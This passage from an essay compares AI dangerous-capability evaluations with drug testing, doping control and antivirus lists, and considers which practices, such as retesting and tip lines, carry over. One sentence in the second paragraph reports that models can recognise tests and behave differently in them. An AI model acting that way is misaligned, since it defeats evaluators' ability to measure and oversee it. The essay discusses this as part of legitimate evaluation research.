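The calculation applies to any fixed list, but the older fields differ from AI in ways that affect what we can learn from their records. The most obvious difference is where new hazards come from. Chemists make many new drugs to stay outside a law or a test. Cohen dismissed the idea that a computer virus might arise by accident, comparing it to monkeys at keyboards. AI abilities, by contrast, mostly arise without anyone designing them. Developers train a model on a lot of material and then find out what it can do, which Sam Altman of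 OpenAI, quoted by Barnett and Thiergart, called "a fun guessing game". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected abilities are often discovered only after a system is in use.

This removes one of the main reasons drug lists go out of date. Controlling nitazenes gave makers a motive to switch to orphines, but adding cryptanalysis to a list gives a model no comparable reason to become good at something else. AI evaluation is not entirely free of evasion, because models can recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. The absence of a designer also means that there may be nobody to alert the testers. Several people knew about THG before the laboratory did, and one of them eventually sent in a syringe. Nobody could have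 given a similar warning that Mythos Preview could find a weakness in HAWK, because nobody knew until Anthropic's researchers tried it.

A model is easier to keep and retest than a urine sample, but a mistake can do far more harm. When a hospital panel misses a drug, doctors may treat one patient wrongly, whereas a missed ability is present in every copy of the model. Meletis and colleagues describe weighing the chance of a miss by its consequences. On that basis, a 10% chance might be tolerable for a blood sample but unacceptable for a model.

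One cell-based test can detect many synthetic cannabinoids because they act on the same receptor, but AI harms have no such common pathway. Helping someone make a pathogen, breaking a cipher and flattering a troubled user share nothing that a test could measure.

A critic could use these differences to make a serious case against the comparison. Drug control, doping control and antivirus software all face people who study the tests to evade them, so their failures may greatly exaggerate how much a fixed list misses when nobody is trying to get around it. AI abilities also tend to rise together, so the existing tests provide some information about abilities they don't directly measure. The older fields improved by learning from poisonings, scandals and infections. If a single AI failure could be catastrophic, a method that depends on learning from failures is the wrong one to copy, and the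 comparison may be harmful if it makes that method look normal.

The critic is right that nothing in the drug record supports a numerical estimate of how many dangerous abilities AI evaluations miss. The objection about learning from disasters also has merit, but it weakens the case for relying on lists at least as much as it weakens the comparison.

The comparison with drugs still holds on the narrower point of coverage, which doesn't depend on an adversary. A test that can't detect something will miss it whether somebody hid it, nobody thought of it or it didn't exist when the test was designed. Norbolethone was an abandoned medicine, and AMB-FUBINACA was already illegal in Louisiana when it reached Brooklyn. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at cryptanalysis went unnoticed for months, although nobody concealed it. The routine tests couldn't detect any of the three.

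### Which practices carry over

Retesting is the easiest practice to adopt and, judging by the Olympic retests, probably the best value. The benefit depends on using new tests. In the worked example, a second independent run of the same tests would raise sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.99 but lower the chance of a hidden ability only from about 10.3% to 9.2%.

Testing on later items also applies to AI evaluations, because an AI benchmark whose answers were in the training data has the same weakness that TESSERACT exposed in tests of malware classifiers. Evaluators cannot use frozen tests to estimate coverage until developers have published many more late discoveries.

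Warnings may come earlier for AI than for drugs. The European drug network usually learns of a substance after someone has begun to sell it. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography while the models were unreleased, promptly told the US government, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. But a drug warning includes the measurements that let other laboratories look for the same substance, while the companies are withholding their methods. Other developers know what kind of ability to test for but have to work out the test themselves.

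Tip lines are worth having for AI too. In doping, a tip can come from somebody who knows the secret, but an AI developer is more likely to hear from a user or employee who has seen something odd and isn't sure it matters, as with the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update. Whoever receives the report therefore needs time and authority to investigate a vague impression.

Measures that target a whole class of drugs carry over to AI better as rules than as tests. A rule covering a broad category such as cyberattacks can commit a developer to act on an ability it didn't foresee, as sport's clause on similar substances covered THG. Tests carry over less well because AI has no equivalent of the shared molecular core that lets an antibody recognise an unfamiliar fentanyl.

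Effect measures are the hardest to copy from drug testing, since trials with novices cover only the tasks that evaluators choose. The closest to a general measure is a combined benchmark score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That acceleration is a good reason to search more widely for dangerous capabilities.
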